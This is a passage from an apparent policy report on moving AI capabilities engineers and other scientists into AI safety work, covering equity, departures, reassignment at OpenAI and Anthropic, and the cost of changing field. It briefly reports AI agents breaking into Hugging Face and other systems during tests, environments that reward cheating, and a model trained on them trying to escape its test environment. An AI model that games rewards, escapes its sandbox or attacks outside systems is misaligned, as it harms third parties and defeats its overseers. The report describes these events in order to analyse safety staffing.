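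Politics also deters candidates in the United States. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly in part because of its hostility to Anthropic. His replacement resigned within months, and the agency has stopped publishing its research. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report of plans to move three senior CAISI officials. An engineer considering a two-year tour can't be confident that the job will last or that anyone outside government will see the work.

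### Moving between regulators and companies

Regulators want former AI company staff for their knowledge of how developers train and release models. But an evaluator who hopes to work for OpenAI next year has a reason not to upset the company, and one who still owns its shares has a stronger reason. The AI Office applies conflict-of-interest rules to its new posts.

Some restrictions hamper regulators more than others. A former OpenAI employee who can't work on OpenAI cases for two years can still work on Google's and Anthropic's. Banning officials from joining any AI company after they leave would protect independence better, but it would defeat the purpose of short tours, after which people are expected to return to industry. A sensible compromise would be to require officials to sell their shares, stay off their former employer's cases, and wait some months before joining a company they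 have investigated.

Public bodies also recruit from each other. The EU AI Office hired Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute, and at least two of the Office's staff moved the other way in 2025. These moves may put people in jobs that suit them better, but they don't increase the number of people who can do the work.

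## What would draw engineers out of commercial AI development?

A handful of people have left frontier developers in 2026 because they feared what AI might do. Most of them already worked on safety, and neither of the two best-known people who left capabilities work had taken a safety job by late November. Unvested shares are probably the strongest reason for the rest to stay, and no nonprofit can match their value.

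### Pay and shares

Anthropic pays staff software engineers a base salary of $350,000 to $850,000, according to Fortune figures cited in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. METR advertises salaries of up to $503,000, which is within that range, so salary alone would not stop every engineer from moving.

Shares are a much bigger obstacle. AI companies usually grant employees shares, or options to buy shares at a fixed price, that vest (become the employee's outright) in stages. Employees who leave lose whatever has not vested. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that options on $1 million of Anthropic stock awarded in 2024 are now worth about $66 million on average once they vest. If such an award vested evenly over four years, an employee who left after two would lose $33 million, or about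 66 years' pay at METR's top rate. The extra $100 million a year imagined earlier for hiring supervisors would make up that loss for three people.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at $83 each. Hill.com, which tracks shares in private companies, estimates that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold more than $1 million in equity and about 2,800 hold more than $10 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Hill.com's Andrew Benson says in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* that very few employees had left, and that staff understood what leaving could cost them. Benson is judging from outside the company, and some employees presumably stay because they like the work or believe in the company.

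The listing could also make it easier for employees to leave. Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98 billion at the end of June, and about $50 billion of that had vested, according to the company filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The limits on selling shares after the listing apply to former employees as well as current ones, so waiting to sell is not in itself a reason to stay. Someone with $10 million in vested shares can afford to work for a nonprofit salary or unpaid.

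More early employees may therefore leave in 2027. They would be useful recruits because many have the experience to supervise others. But Anthropic had only 940 employees at the end of 2024, so most of its staff are recent hires, and much of their equity has yet to vest. The company can also grant more shares to anyone it wants to keep.

Non-compete clauses matter less, at least in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because the state's courts refuse to enforce most of them.

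### Access and freedom

Frontier developers have unreleased models and enormous computing power, which are hard to get elsewhere. Celia Ford suggests in the newsletter issue *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim) that this may attract some experts more than money does. She cites Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who joined OpenAI this year and argues that decisions made inside the companies will matter more to the future of AI than most people realise.

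But employees can't always use a company's resources for the research they think most important. Rishub Jain joined Google DeepMind's safety team in 2023 after working on AlphaFold, the company's protein-folding system. In 2024 he and colleagues found that people and AI together were modestly better at spotting vulnerabilities than AI alone. Jain wanted to continue this research, his colleagues disagreed, and he left the team. He carried on in his own time and paid for some of the computing himself.

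Jain left DeepMind in May 2026 and started a nonprofit, Sampura Research, with another former Google employee, Joshua Jacob. According to NDTV Profit, they have raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged. They are building a "judge" that combines people and AI to catch unsafe behaviour in models. Jain had asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover research expenses, and its staff encouraged him to propose a more ambitious plan. He says he will have more resources for this work at a nonprofit, although Google spends billions on AI.

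Sampura shows that a funder can draw an experienced researcher out of a company by offering control over a project. It is weaker evidence about capabilities engineers, because Jain had moved into safety work three years earlier, while still at DeepMind. Independence also doesn't make the project's idea right, and Jain accepts that AI alone may turn out to be the best judge of AI.

Outside organisations could compete better for researchers if they had more access to the newest models. The UK's AI Security Institute already has some access, and Amodei's embedded evaluators would too. A researcher who mainly wants to study these models would then have less reason to work for the company that makes them.

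### Making safety work prestigious

Frontier developers attract people who like hard problems and talented colleagues. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, competed for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the six people on his team later worked for AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

Some people in AI safety have proposed using fellowships, conferences and personal conversations with capabilities researchers to raise the prestige of safety work, until a capabilities job is seen like a job at an oil company, as well paid but not admired. Critics reply that there are hundreds of thousands of AI researchers and engineers, and that several famous ones have spent dozens of hours on the arguments without changing their minds. They also worry that researchers would resent an organised campaign to convert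 them.

Supporters think that fewer than 1,000 people are responsible for most progress in general capabilities. If so, spending ten hours talking with each of them is feasible, since it would take about six person-years. It is much less clear whether the conversations would work. A friend once tried to persuade Coxon to give up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, arguing that it could be dangerous for the world, but Coxon did not leave.

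People already working in AI safety respect safety organisations. Josh Engels, for example, turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI to join METR. There is little sign that METR appeals as much to engineers who train models.

### Who left in 2026, and where did they go?

| Person | Previous work | Type of work | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining at OpenAI, then Anthropic | Capabilities | Public campaigning; plans to join a nonprofit |
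| Robert O'Callahan | Tools for designing AI chips at Google DeepMind | Capabilities | His own debugging tools |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind's AGI safety team | Safety | METR |
| Alex Turner | Safety research at Google DeepMind | Safety | Written statement to a Senate hearing; no employer named in NDTV Profit's report |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic's safety team | Safety | METR |
| Bilal Chughtai | AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind | Safety | Helping more people work on catastrophic AI risk |

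Engels said he moved because he thought the stakes were so high. In Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, he says he will study how models become misaligned during training and whether existing safeguards are adequate. Turner's reason was his objection to Google licensing its technology to the Pentagon without binding restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

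A safety researcher who moves from DeepMind to METR adds to the number of people doing independent testing but not to the number in the safety field. Only Coxon and O'Callahan could have made the field larger.

Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He could afford this better than many colleagues because he still held shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before. He has since promised to give everything he makes from them to AI safety organisations. In The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he says he would ideally do safety research, but he thinks there is too little time and that only political action will slow the companies down.

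O'Callahan's team was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. He found it "practically impossible" to transfer to a Google project that would not speed AI up. According to Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'*, he plans to maintain his existing debugging tools and study how AI agents debug code, which is not obviously safety work. He had planned his departure around a backpacking trip and said his decision to leave was unrelated to the other resignations.

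Events seem to have influenced Coxon more than his friend's argument did. He had read *Superintelligence* at school and watched safety colleagues leave OpenAI. In May 2026 he switched to Anthropic, which he thought was more open about safety. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Coxon took his concerns to his managers and resigned in September.

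If other engineers decide the same way, a recruiter's timing matters a great deal. An engineer who has just resigned is unusually easy to recruit, but only if a suitable post is ready. More than two months after leaving, Coxon was still only planning to join a nonprofit. A funder that wanted people like him could approve a few posts in advance and offer them within days of a resignation.

### More than 1,100 signatures

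The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" seems to show a large pool of potential recruits. El Patagónico reports 550 signatories from Anthropic, 369 from OpenAI, 202 from Google, 73 from Meta and a few from other companies. The four figures total 1,194, and later reports put the overall count above 1,300. Anthropic's 550 signatories equal about a tenth of its September workforce.

These employees gave up very little by signing. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter, and Amodei signed it himself, so signatories were not defying their managers. The signatories also asked governments to act, not employees. An engineer can want every company to slow down together and still think that resigning alone would achieve nothing and lose her her shares.

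The number of signatures could also understate how many people are worried. thezvi, a newsletter that supports slowing AI down, claims that cultural pressure and the need for permission discourage current employees from speaking publicly about extinction risk. Its evidence is that former employees give most of the interviews on the subject, but that would also be expected if the most worried people tend to leave.

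Nobody has published a survey of how many signatories would change jobs, or on what terms. If 5% of the 1,194 changed jobs, that would be about 60 people, as many as the $100 million plan for new supervisors needed. But some signatories already work on safety and others are not engineers, so perhaps closer to 30 of those 60 would be capabilities engineers.

### The flow in the other direction

AI companies are hiring experts who might otherwise have studied or regulated them. The economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas recently left academic jobs for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind. Jones devised the equation for research output that this report used earlier to estimate how many researchers AI safety needs. Two philosophy professors, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin, also joined DeepMind.

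The pay gap is large here too. Ford gives median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000 for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics, and says that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. She concedes that academics have bad incentives too, and that people at AI companies have so far criticised their employers quite openly. But she worries that some topics will still be off limits, and that experts surrounded by industry colleagues will gradually come to think like them. These moves reduce the number of experts who can judge the companies from outside, though not necessarily the amount of safety work, since a philosopher may do more of it at DeepMind than at a university.

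Engineers who leave a frontier developer can also start their own commercial laboratory. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites The Economist's count of 29 new laboratories that raised $23 billion over two years. That is about $11.5 billion a year, more than ten times the AI grants that Coefficient Giving expects for 2026.

Some of these laboratories say their aim is safety. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has reportedly raised $8 billion and says it will advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. Whether its engineers have left capabilities work depends on whether one classifies research by its aim or its effect.

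Hiring at the large companies far exceeds all the departures. Between the end of 2024 and September 2026, Anthropic grew by about 4,360 people, or nearly seven a day. At that rate, it added as many people as are in the table above in less than a day.

### How much does the employer lose?

According to the replaceability argument, one engineer's departure barely slows a frontier developer. The loss depends on how long the post stays empty and how good the replacement is.

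Suppose a company takes six months to replace an engineer and the new one is 90% as productive. Over three years, the company loses six months of work while the post is empty, then a tenth of the remaining 30 months, which is another three months. The total is nine months out of 36, or 25% of that post's output. In general, if d is the delay in months, q is the replacement's productivity as a fraction of the leaver's, and T is the period in months,

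share lost = [d + (T − d)(1 − q)] / T

| Months until someone fills the post | Replacement's productivity | Output lost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3% |
| 6 | 90% | 25% |
| 12 | 80% | 47% |
| 18 | 70% | 65% |
| Nobody fills it | – | 100% |

The lower rows are more likely when the leaver's skills are rare. O'Callahan wrote that his own departure would have a minimal effect, because millions of people contribute to AI's acceleration, but that it would have some effect because some of his skills are uncommon (reported in Infobae's *Un trabajador de Google abandona su puesto por temor a una IA* (2026)). A specialist's absence can also slow colleagues down. If five colleagues each work 10% more slowly during a six-month vacancy, the company loses another three months of work, and the 25% becomes 33%.

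Scarcity also affects where the replacement comes from. If Anthropic replaces its engineer with one from OpenAI, OpenAI then has a vacancy. The industry recovers most of the loss only when a company hires someone from outside capabilities work. If no suitable outsider exists, the industry is short one engineer for the full three years, however quickly Anthropic fills its post.

Even then, one person's move helps safety much more than it slows capabilities work. Suppose 100 people leave a capabilities workforce of 10,000 for a safety field of 600. If each post they leave loses 25% of its output, capabilities work shrinks by only 0.25%, while the safety field grows by 17%, minus any productivity the newcomers lose by changing subject. The main reason to recruit capabilities engineers is therefore what they would add to safety.

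Hiring replacements would offset less of the loss if a large share of engineers left at once. The earlier estimate that moving a third of capabilities researchers would slow progress by about 18% assumed that their posts stayed empty. If replacements limited the loss to 25% per post, the slowdown would be only about 4%. But no company could find thousands of replacements 90% as good within six months, so the true figure would probably be closer to 18% than to 4%.

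### Stopping together

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* describes a conditional pledge meant to use this effect. An employee would promise to stop capabilities work for a set number of months, but only if a minimum number of employees at every frontier developer promised the same. Pledgers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse all work except safety research. A website would check where they worked and publish running totals, but keep their names secret until enough people had signed.

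The pledge would remove one good reason against stopping work alone, which is that a rival or a replacement would carry on. It would also measure engineers' willingness to stop more reliably than an open letter, because signatories might have to stop work.

It is still a proposal, and its author cannot run it. Employees might lose their jobs, and some lack the savings to go several months without pay. Staff on H-1B visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The website would also have to confirm that someone worked at a company such as OpenAI without the company finding out, and the proposal has no solution to that.

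The requirement that every developer take part is an even bigger difficulty. The list of companies includes xAI, now SpaceXAI, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. "Pacing the Frontier" had no signatories from SpaceXAI when it appeared, although signing risked far less than a walkout would. Too few volunteers at one company would prevent the whole stoppage. Leaving that company out would make the pledge easier to trigger, but a commenter estimated that less trusted developers were only two to five months behind the leaders, and a long stoppage would let them catch up.

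### The case for staying

Some people who share Coxon's fears think they can do more inside a company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly said Coxon was right while still working there. A safety lead can test models before release and argue with the people who decide whether to release them. If they left, their replacement might be less worried or less willing to object. So the prospect of being replaced gives a concerned safety researcher a reason to stay, even though it makes a capabilities engineer's departure less effective.

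Engineers who stay can also fund other people's safety work. Anthropic will match donations of vested shares three to one for employees hired before 17 May 2024, who can pledge up to half their holdings. An employee with $10 million in vested shares could give $5 million and the company would add $15 million. The $20 million total would pay METR's top salary for 40 years. But the field needs supervisors more than money, so an experienced engineer may contribute more by working in it than by donating.

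Coxon considered a safety role at Anthropic before he resigned. He decided that even this would feel like being "complicit in the race", according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. Yet he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that he worried about what competitive pressure would lead it to do later.

The case for staying is strong for someone who can delay a release or get a dangerous result published, and weaker for a junior safety researcher whose managers can ignore her findings. It hardly applies to an engineer like O'Callahan. He considered trying to influence events from inside Google but concluded that he would not have a significant effect, while his daily work made AI cheaper and faster.

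## Can AI companies reassign their own engineers to safety work?

Frontier developers can reassign engineers within weeks, as Anthropic did with about 150 in the spring of 2026. Making such moves last is much harder. Anthropic always meant its transfers to be temporary, and little of the work seems to have been safety research. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which drew on researchers from across the company, lasted less than a year.

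### Why reassignment is fast

An engineer who changes teams keeps her salary and unvested shares. She already knows the company's code and may already have permission to use its unreleased models. She can also do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, which OpenAI says is often difficult for independent researchers. An outside recruit may need months of interviews before starting to learn the code.

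The companies think general machine learning skills transfer well. *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a recruiting post for the team that builds safeguards against misuse, asks for a strong machine learning background but no specific safety experience. Recruiters have a reason to make a job sound open to everyone, but Anthropic would presumably accept its own engineers on the same terms.

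A company can reassign a large number of people by the field's standards. At its recent growth rate, the entire AI safety and governance field adds about 400 posts a year. Anthropic moved more than a third as many people in one spring.

### What holds it back

Product deadlines are the most obvious obstacle. A manager whose team has to ship a feature in June has little reason to lend out her best engineers in April, and may offer the ones she can most easily spare. Anthropic avoided this problem by making the effort company-wide and prioritising it over other work, including research where necessary. This meant pausing most new product features, which a company can accept more easily for a few months than for a few years.

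A safety team's computing budget matters as much as its staffing, because a researcher who joins the team but can't get time on the company's chips will produce very little.

Many product engineers also lack research training. They can restrict access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or build a tool that blocks suspicious actions, but designing an experiment to find out whether a model is hiding its aims takes a different skill. This is consistent with the MATS finding that companies fill engineering posts in safety from within. If an engineer needs six months to become useful at research, a three-month transfer is too short to produce useful research.

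### Superalignment, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out within four years how to align superintelligence. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023) says the team combined the existing alignment group with researchers from elsewhere in the company. OpenAI also invited machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to "make the switch". The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it then had to this effort.

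The team never received close to that share, according to six people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). It received a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter. When the team asked for more between revisions, senior managers routinely refused.

Nobody had defined the promise precisely. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2.5% of the total by the fourth year, and 5% would be 0.6%.

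The team also depended on one powerful supporter, its co-leader Ilya Sutskever. In November 2023 he voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and after Altman returned, Sutskever stopped working at the company. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after that, though one said it had existed from the start. When Sutskever and his co-leader Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25 within the company. OpenAI did not comment on Kahn's report.

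Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's criticism by promising more testing of models under development and "harmony of safety and capabilities". The company's later reorganisations followed that idea.

### OpenAI's reorganisations, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team and moved the staff to other teams. The team's departing leader, Miles Brundage, said the economists would go to the company's chief economist, but Fortune (2024) noted that he did not specify where the others went. In February 2026 the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which Gizmodo describes as the apparent successor to Superalignment.

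The largest change came in July 2026. OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under Mia Glaese, who became Vice President of Research and Safety, according to a Wired report relayed by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, under Glaese. Glaese already had a background in safety as head of alignment.

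In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said the company still had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, points out that the two accounts describe much the same arrangement, in which senior people in existing teams are each responsible for one kind of risk. The dispute is about whether this still counts as a team. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that Preparedness's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

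Reassignment can also take people out of safety. Aleksander Madry led Preparedness at OpenAI from 2023 until mid-2024, when the company moved him to a role on AI reasoning. He left in May 2026 to work on AI's economic uses, then announced in October that he would return to work on safety with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) quotes him as saying safety now had to become a central priority. No frontier developer seems to have announced a larger move into safety work since October.

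### Anthropic's 150 engineers

Anthropic's transfer began in early April 2026, months before it disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the security team had decided the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, because its new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and staff were using far more autonomous AI agents.

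Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left pretraining and reinforcement learning for a time to work on safeguards and security. Among other things, the effort reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights, and blocked outbound traffic from the company's computing clusters by default. Anthropic set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its previous work, and most had met them by early summer.

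Anthropic does not say what share of this was safety research. Protecting a dangerous model from theft counts as safety work, but most reliability and ordinary privacy work does not. If the 150 engineers spent three months on these tasks, they did about 38 person-years of work. If a third of that was relevant security work, AI safety gained about 12 person-years. That is useful but modest compared with the 30 full-time security staff per developer assumed in the earlier section's task list.

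Glass.ai attributed 119 safety staff to Anthropic in March. Adding 150 people would have more than doubled that headcount in May, but only on paper and for a few months.

The transfer need not have slowed the company's other work for long, either. At its recent rate of nearly seven new employees a day, Anthropic hires 150 people in about three weeks.

A less visible reassignment that April may have mattered more. Anthropic stopped all changes to the reinforcement learning environments for its main models for about a month, and asked the engineers who had built them to test and repair them. These environments are practice tasks with automatic scoring that models learn from, and some of them reward cheating. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as cheating or broken tasks. The engineers didn't need a new team or much retraining, because they were fixing their own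 work.

Anthropic later tested how much such repairs matter by training a model on 80 environments that models could cheat in. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. The company's ordinary models misbehaved less. Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and the repairs also have commercial value because customers don't want a model that cheats on their tasks.

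The spring effort still missed an important gap in Anthropic's monitoring. The company says it did not adequately monitor evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, where the incidents it disclosed in July took place. Moving many people to safety work quickly does not ensure that they work on the weakest point.

### Can anyone outside check?

Outsiders can see a few results of these moves, such as published research, but not who is working on what. The figure of 150 comes only from Anthropic, which gave no breakdown by task or exact end date. OpenAI hasn't said publicly how many of the 25 people from Superalignment continued doing safety research.

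Employees could fill some of the gaps, but talking to outsiders may have become riskier. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He says managers told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the firings had to do with raising safety concerns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but either way, other employees now have more reason not to disclose, for example, that a safety team has lost half its staff.

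### Merged or separate?

On a favourable reading, OpenAI's merger makes safety part of everyone's job. An executive in charge of both research and safety can move an engineer from training to safety without negotiating with another department. Safety staff can see a problem while a model is still in training, when it is easier to fix.

Critics see a conflict of interest. Glaese reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen, so the people who check the models ultimately answer to the person responsible for building them. aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* quotes a memo in which Chen told staff that demands on safety were rising because OpenAI was training models faster and release cycles had become much shorter. Shorter cycles also mean that the two halves of Glaese's job will conflict more often.

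OpenAI's Superalignment team complicates the case for both separate and merged safety teams. It had its own name, leaders and public promise of computing power, but managers still refused its requests. A separate team that doesn't control its budget may have less influence than a merged one whose manager controls the computing power. However, Superalignment's dissolution was widely noticed, while a merged group can shrink gradually without any announcement.

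The merger is not strong evidence that OpenAI cares less about safety, because the company merges other teams too. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that it broke up its robotics group in November and put the research under Chen. But robotics researchers lose less from such a change, because nobody relies on them to stop a launch.

Four kinds of evidence would help to show which reading is right.

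| Evidence | If safety has spread through the company | If safety has lost its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for computing power | Managers grant most of them, even just before a launch | Managers refuse them when product teams want the chips |
| Disputed releases | Safety staff sometimes win a delay | Releases go ahead on schedule despite objections |
| Staff time a year later | About as many hours go to safety as before | Staff have drifted back to product work |
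| Appeals | Safety leaders can go straight to the board | Every objection has to pass through the research chief |

The best public evidence so far is about model releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A model must now pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

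The delay of a flagship model counts in favour of the merged structure, since a safety organisation with no authority could hardly have caused it. But the delay came after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny. A delay over a problem unknown outside the company would be stronger evidence.

### Making the moves last

The easiest remedy would be for companies to publish the share of their staff who work on safety. The figures would need to be full-time equivalents averaged over a year, so that 150 people transferred for three months count as about 38 rather than 150. They would also need to separate research, security and everyday product safety. Otherwise, a company could raise its safety share by giving existing staff new job titles.

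Reserved computing power is probably easier to verify than staff time, since companies already budget it. Superalignment's experience suggests that a company could commit a fixed percentage of all the computing power it uses each quarter, publish the result, and require the board's approval for any shortfall. But the company could still use all of the reserved computing power on methods like RLHF.

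Voluntary promises are also easy to change. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals, which it hopes will act as a "forcing function" on its departments. In May 2026 it moved resources from two experimental security projects to general hardening and postponed a deadline by four and a half months. In October it retired its main alignment goal while it reconsidered which goals work best. It disclosed and explained both changes. The roadmap doesn't give shares of staff or computing power, so a reader can't tell how many people these changes affected.

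A government could make a minimum share of safety work a licence condition for training or releasing a company's most capable models. The company could not then cancel the commitment because a rival had launched something new. But a company could meet the condition through spending alone, whatever the results, and regulators would need enough technical staff to recognise other work relabelled as safety work. It would be better to require enough staff and computing power for specific tasks, such as investigating every serious warning before release.

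Outside audits would make these commitments more credible. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo will send six people for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

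These assessments cover what models do, not how many people work on safety. The number of people would be much easier to check, and an auditor with access to payroll, team lists and chip usage could probably do it in a few weeks. The Illinois audits may even provide a way to require this check. If a company wrote a minimum share of staff and computing power into its safety framework, the auditors would presumably have to verify it.

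## What does it cost to move scientists into a new field?

Even a modest change of subject is expensive. In US health research, scientists would change their work by 30% only if they expected about $4 million in grants, and those who move a long way tend to produce less influential research afterwards. Engineers who change teams within a company avoid most of these difficulties because they keep their tools and much of their knowledge, but biologists, physicists or mathematicians recruited into AI safety would face them.

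### How much money makes a scientist change topic?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research, often lets scientists propose their own projects. It also sets aside $2 million to $3 million at a time for narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children, and invites applications. The economist Kyle Myers realised that he could use these calls to estimate the cost of getting scientists to change direction. If scientists apply for topics far from their own only when the fund is large, their choices show how much money it takes to attract them to those topics.

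Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, applied this idea to about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. On average, the scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying. He measured distance with software that compares each call with the scientist's earlier papers and gives extra weight to rare shared topics. He also allowed for the rivals that a larger fund attracts. In most versions of his model, a standard deviation of extra similarity raised the chance of applying three to nine times as much as a standard deviation of extra money. The effect is concentrated among very close matches, and the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

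To move a scientist's research topic by one standard deviation, a funder would have to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year. This estimate is from the abstract of an earlier draft of Myers's paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). One standard deviation is a small step. In Myers's example, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine on monkeys would be a very similar next project, and testing a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away. A move from vaccines to AI is far outside the range of his data.

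The $4 million figure is from Myers's article for the London School of Economics, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019). It is much more than any common NIH grant pays. It is better read as a measure of how reluctant scientists are to move than as the cost to society of each move, because the grant also pays for research.

AI researchers may be less reluctant than biomedical scientists to change fields, for two reasons. First, a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while a newcomer to AI can rent computing power by the hour. Second, NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps, meaning topics that few scientists had chosen. Part of the price of moving scientists may therefore reflect how unpopular those topics were, whereas AI safety has thousands of applicants.

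Myers also checked whether the money changed what scientists did. NIH panels judge applications by field of science, but its institutes divide the money by disease, so two equally good applications can have different chances of success. Myers compared such applicants and found that winners of targeted grants published more than losers and kept closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years, and he suspects that a lasting change would cost much more.

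Targeted grants could still be good value. The 2018 draft found their costs and benefits roughly equal to those of ordinary grants. The published paper is more favourable, and says the scientists who pursue targeted grants may be productive enough to more than offset the extra cost.

### What happens to the work?

In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill and colleagues (2025) measured how the impact of scientists' work changes when they move into new areas. For millions of papers, they compared the journals each paper cites with those its authors had cited in their recent work, treating less overlap as a bigger "pivot". About 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with only about 2% of the most distant papers. Patents showed a smaller drop, and the penalty has grown over the past five decades.

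The COVID-19 pandemic was a natural test of moving scientists between fields, because it drew huge numbers of them into one subject at once. COVID papers as a group were heavily cited, but those by scientists from the most distant fields did worse than those by scientists who already worked in nearby ones.

Citations are an imperfect measure of value. Alignment researchers might ignore a good idea in a physicist's alignment paper because they don't know the author or the vocabulary. But Hill and colleagues also found that manuscripts from larger pivots were less likely to get published and that patents from them had less market value. If the same citation penalty applied in AI safety, a funder would need about three recruits from distant fields to get as many highly cited papers as one recruit from a nearby field.

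*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that the penalty for changing fields begins as early as PhD admissions, where applicants from another discipline are at a disadvantage. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of that disadvantage, although the evidence is only suggestive. AI safety employers also rely heavily on recommendations from people they know, so a few weeks working with an established safety researcher might help a physicist more than another online course.

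### People who switch and people who could be made to

These results describe people who moved, but a large mobilisation would need many who would otherwise have stayed in their fields. These recruits could do worse than volunteers, who are often keen and already know something about the new subject. They could also do better, because some volunteers leave a field when their research is failing, while a good offer could attract scientists whose research is going well.

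The pandemic helps to separate these explanations, because it drew in scientists who had no plan to change subject in 2019, and they still faced the penalty. The PhD study points the same way. The outsiders who were admitted were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to produce exceptional research. If admissions committees were merely prejudiced against outsiders, those admitted despite it should have done unusually well. Some of those who left may have changed their minds again, but at least part of the difficulty appears to be real.

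The cost also depends on who chooses to move. Scientists had, on average, a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying to an NIH call, so those who did were presumably among the cheapest to move. The same is likely true of AI safety fellows, many of whom had wanted to work on the subject for years. A funder who recruits a hundred enthusiasts for $200,000 each can't assume that the next thousand people will cost the same.

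### More research or dearer researchers?

Extra money can also go into higher pay for people already in the field. Training new scientists takes years, so when a government suddenly increases research spending, employers compete for the scientists who exist. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) used US survey data on wages and found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was related to defence. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not get the same rises, according to Postrel's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*.

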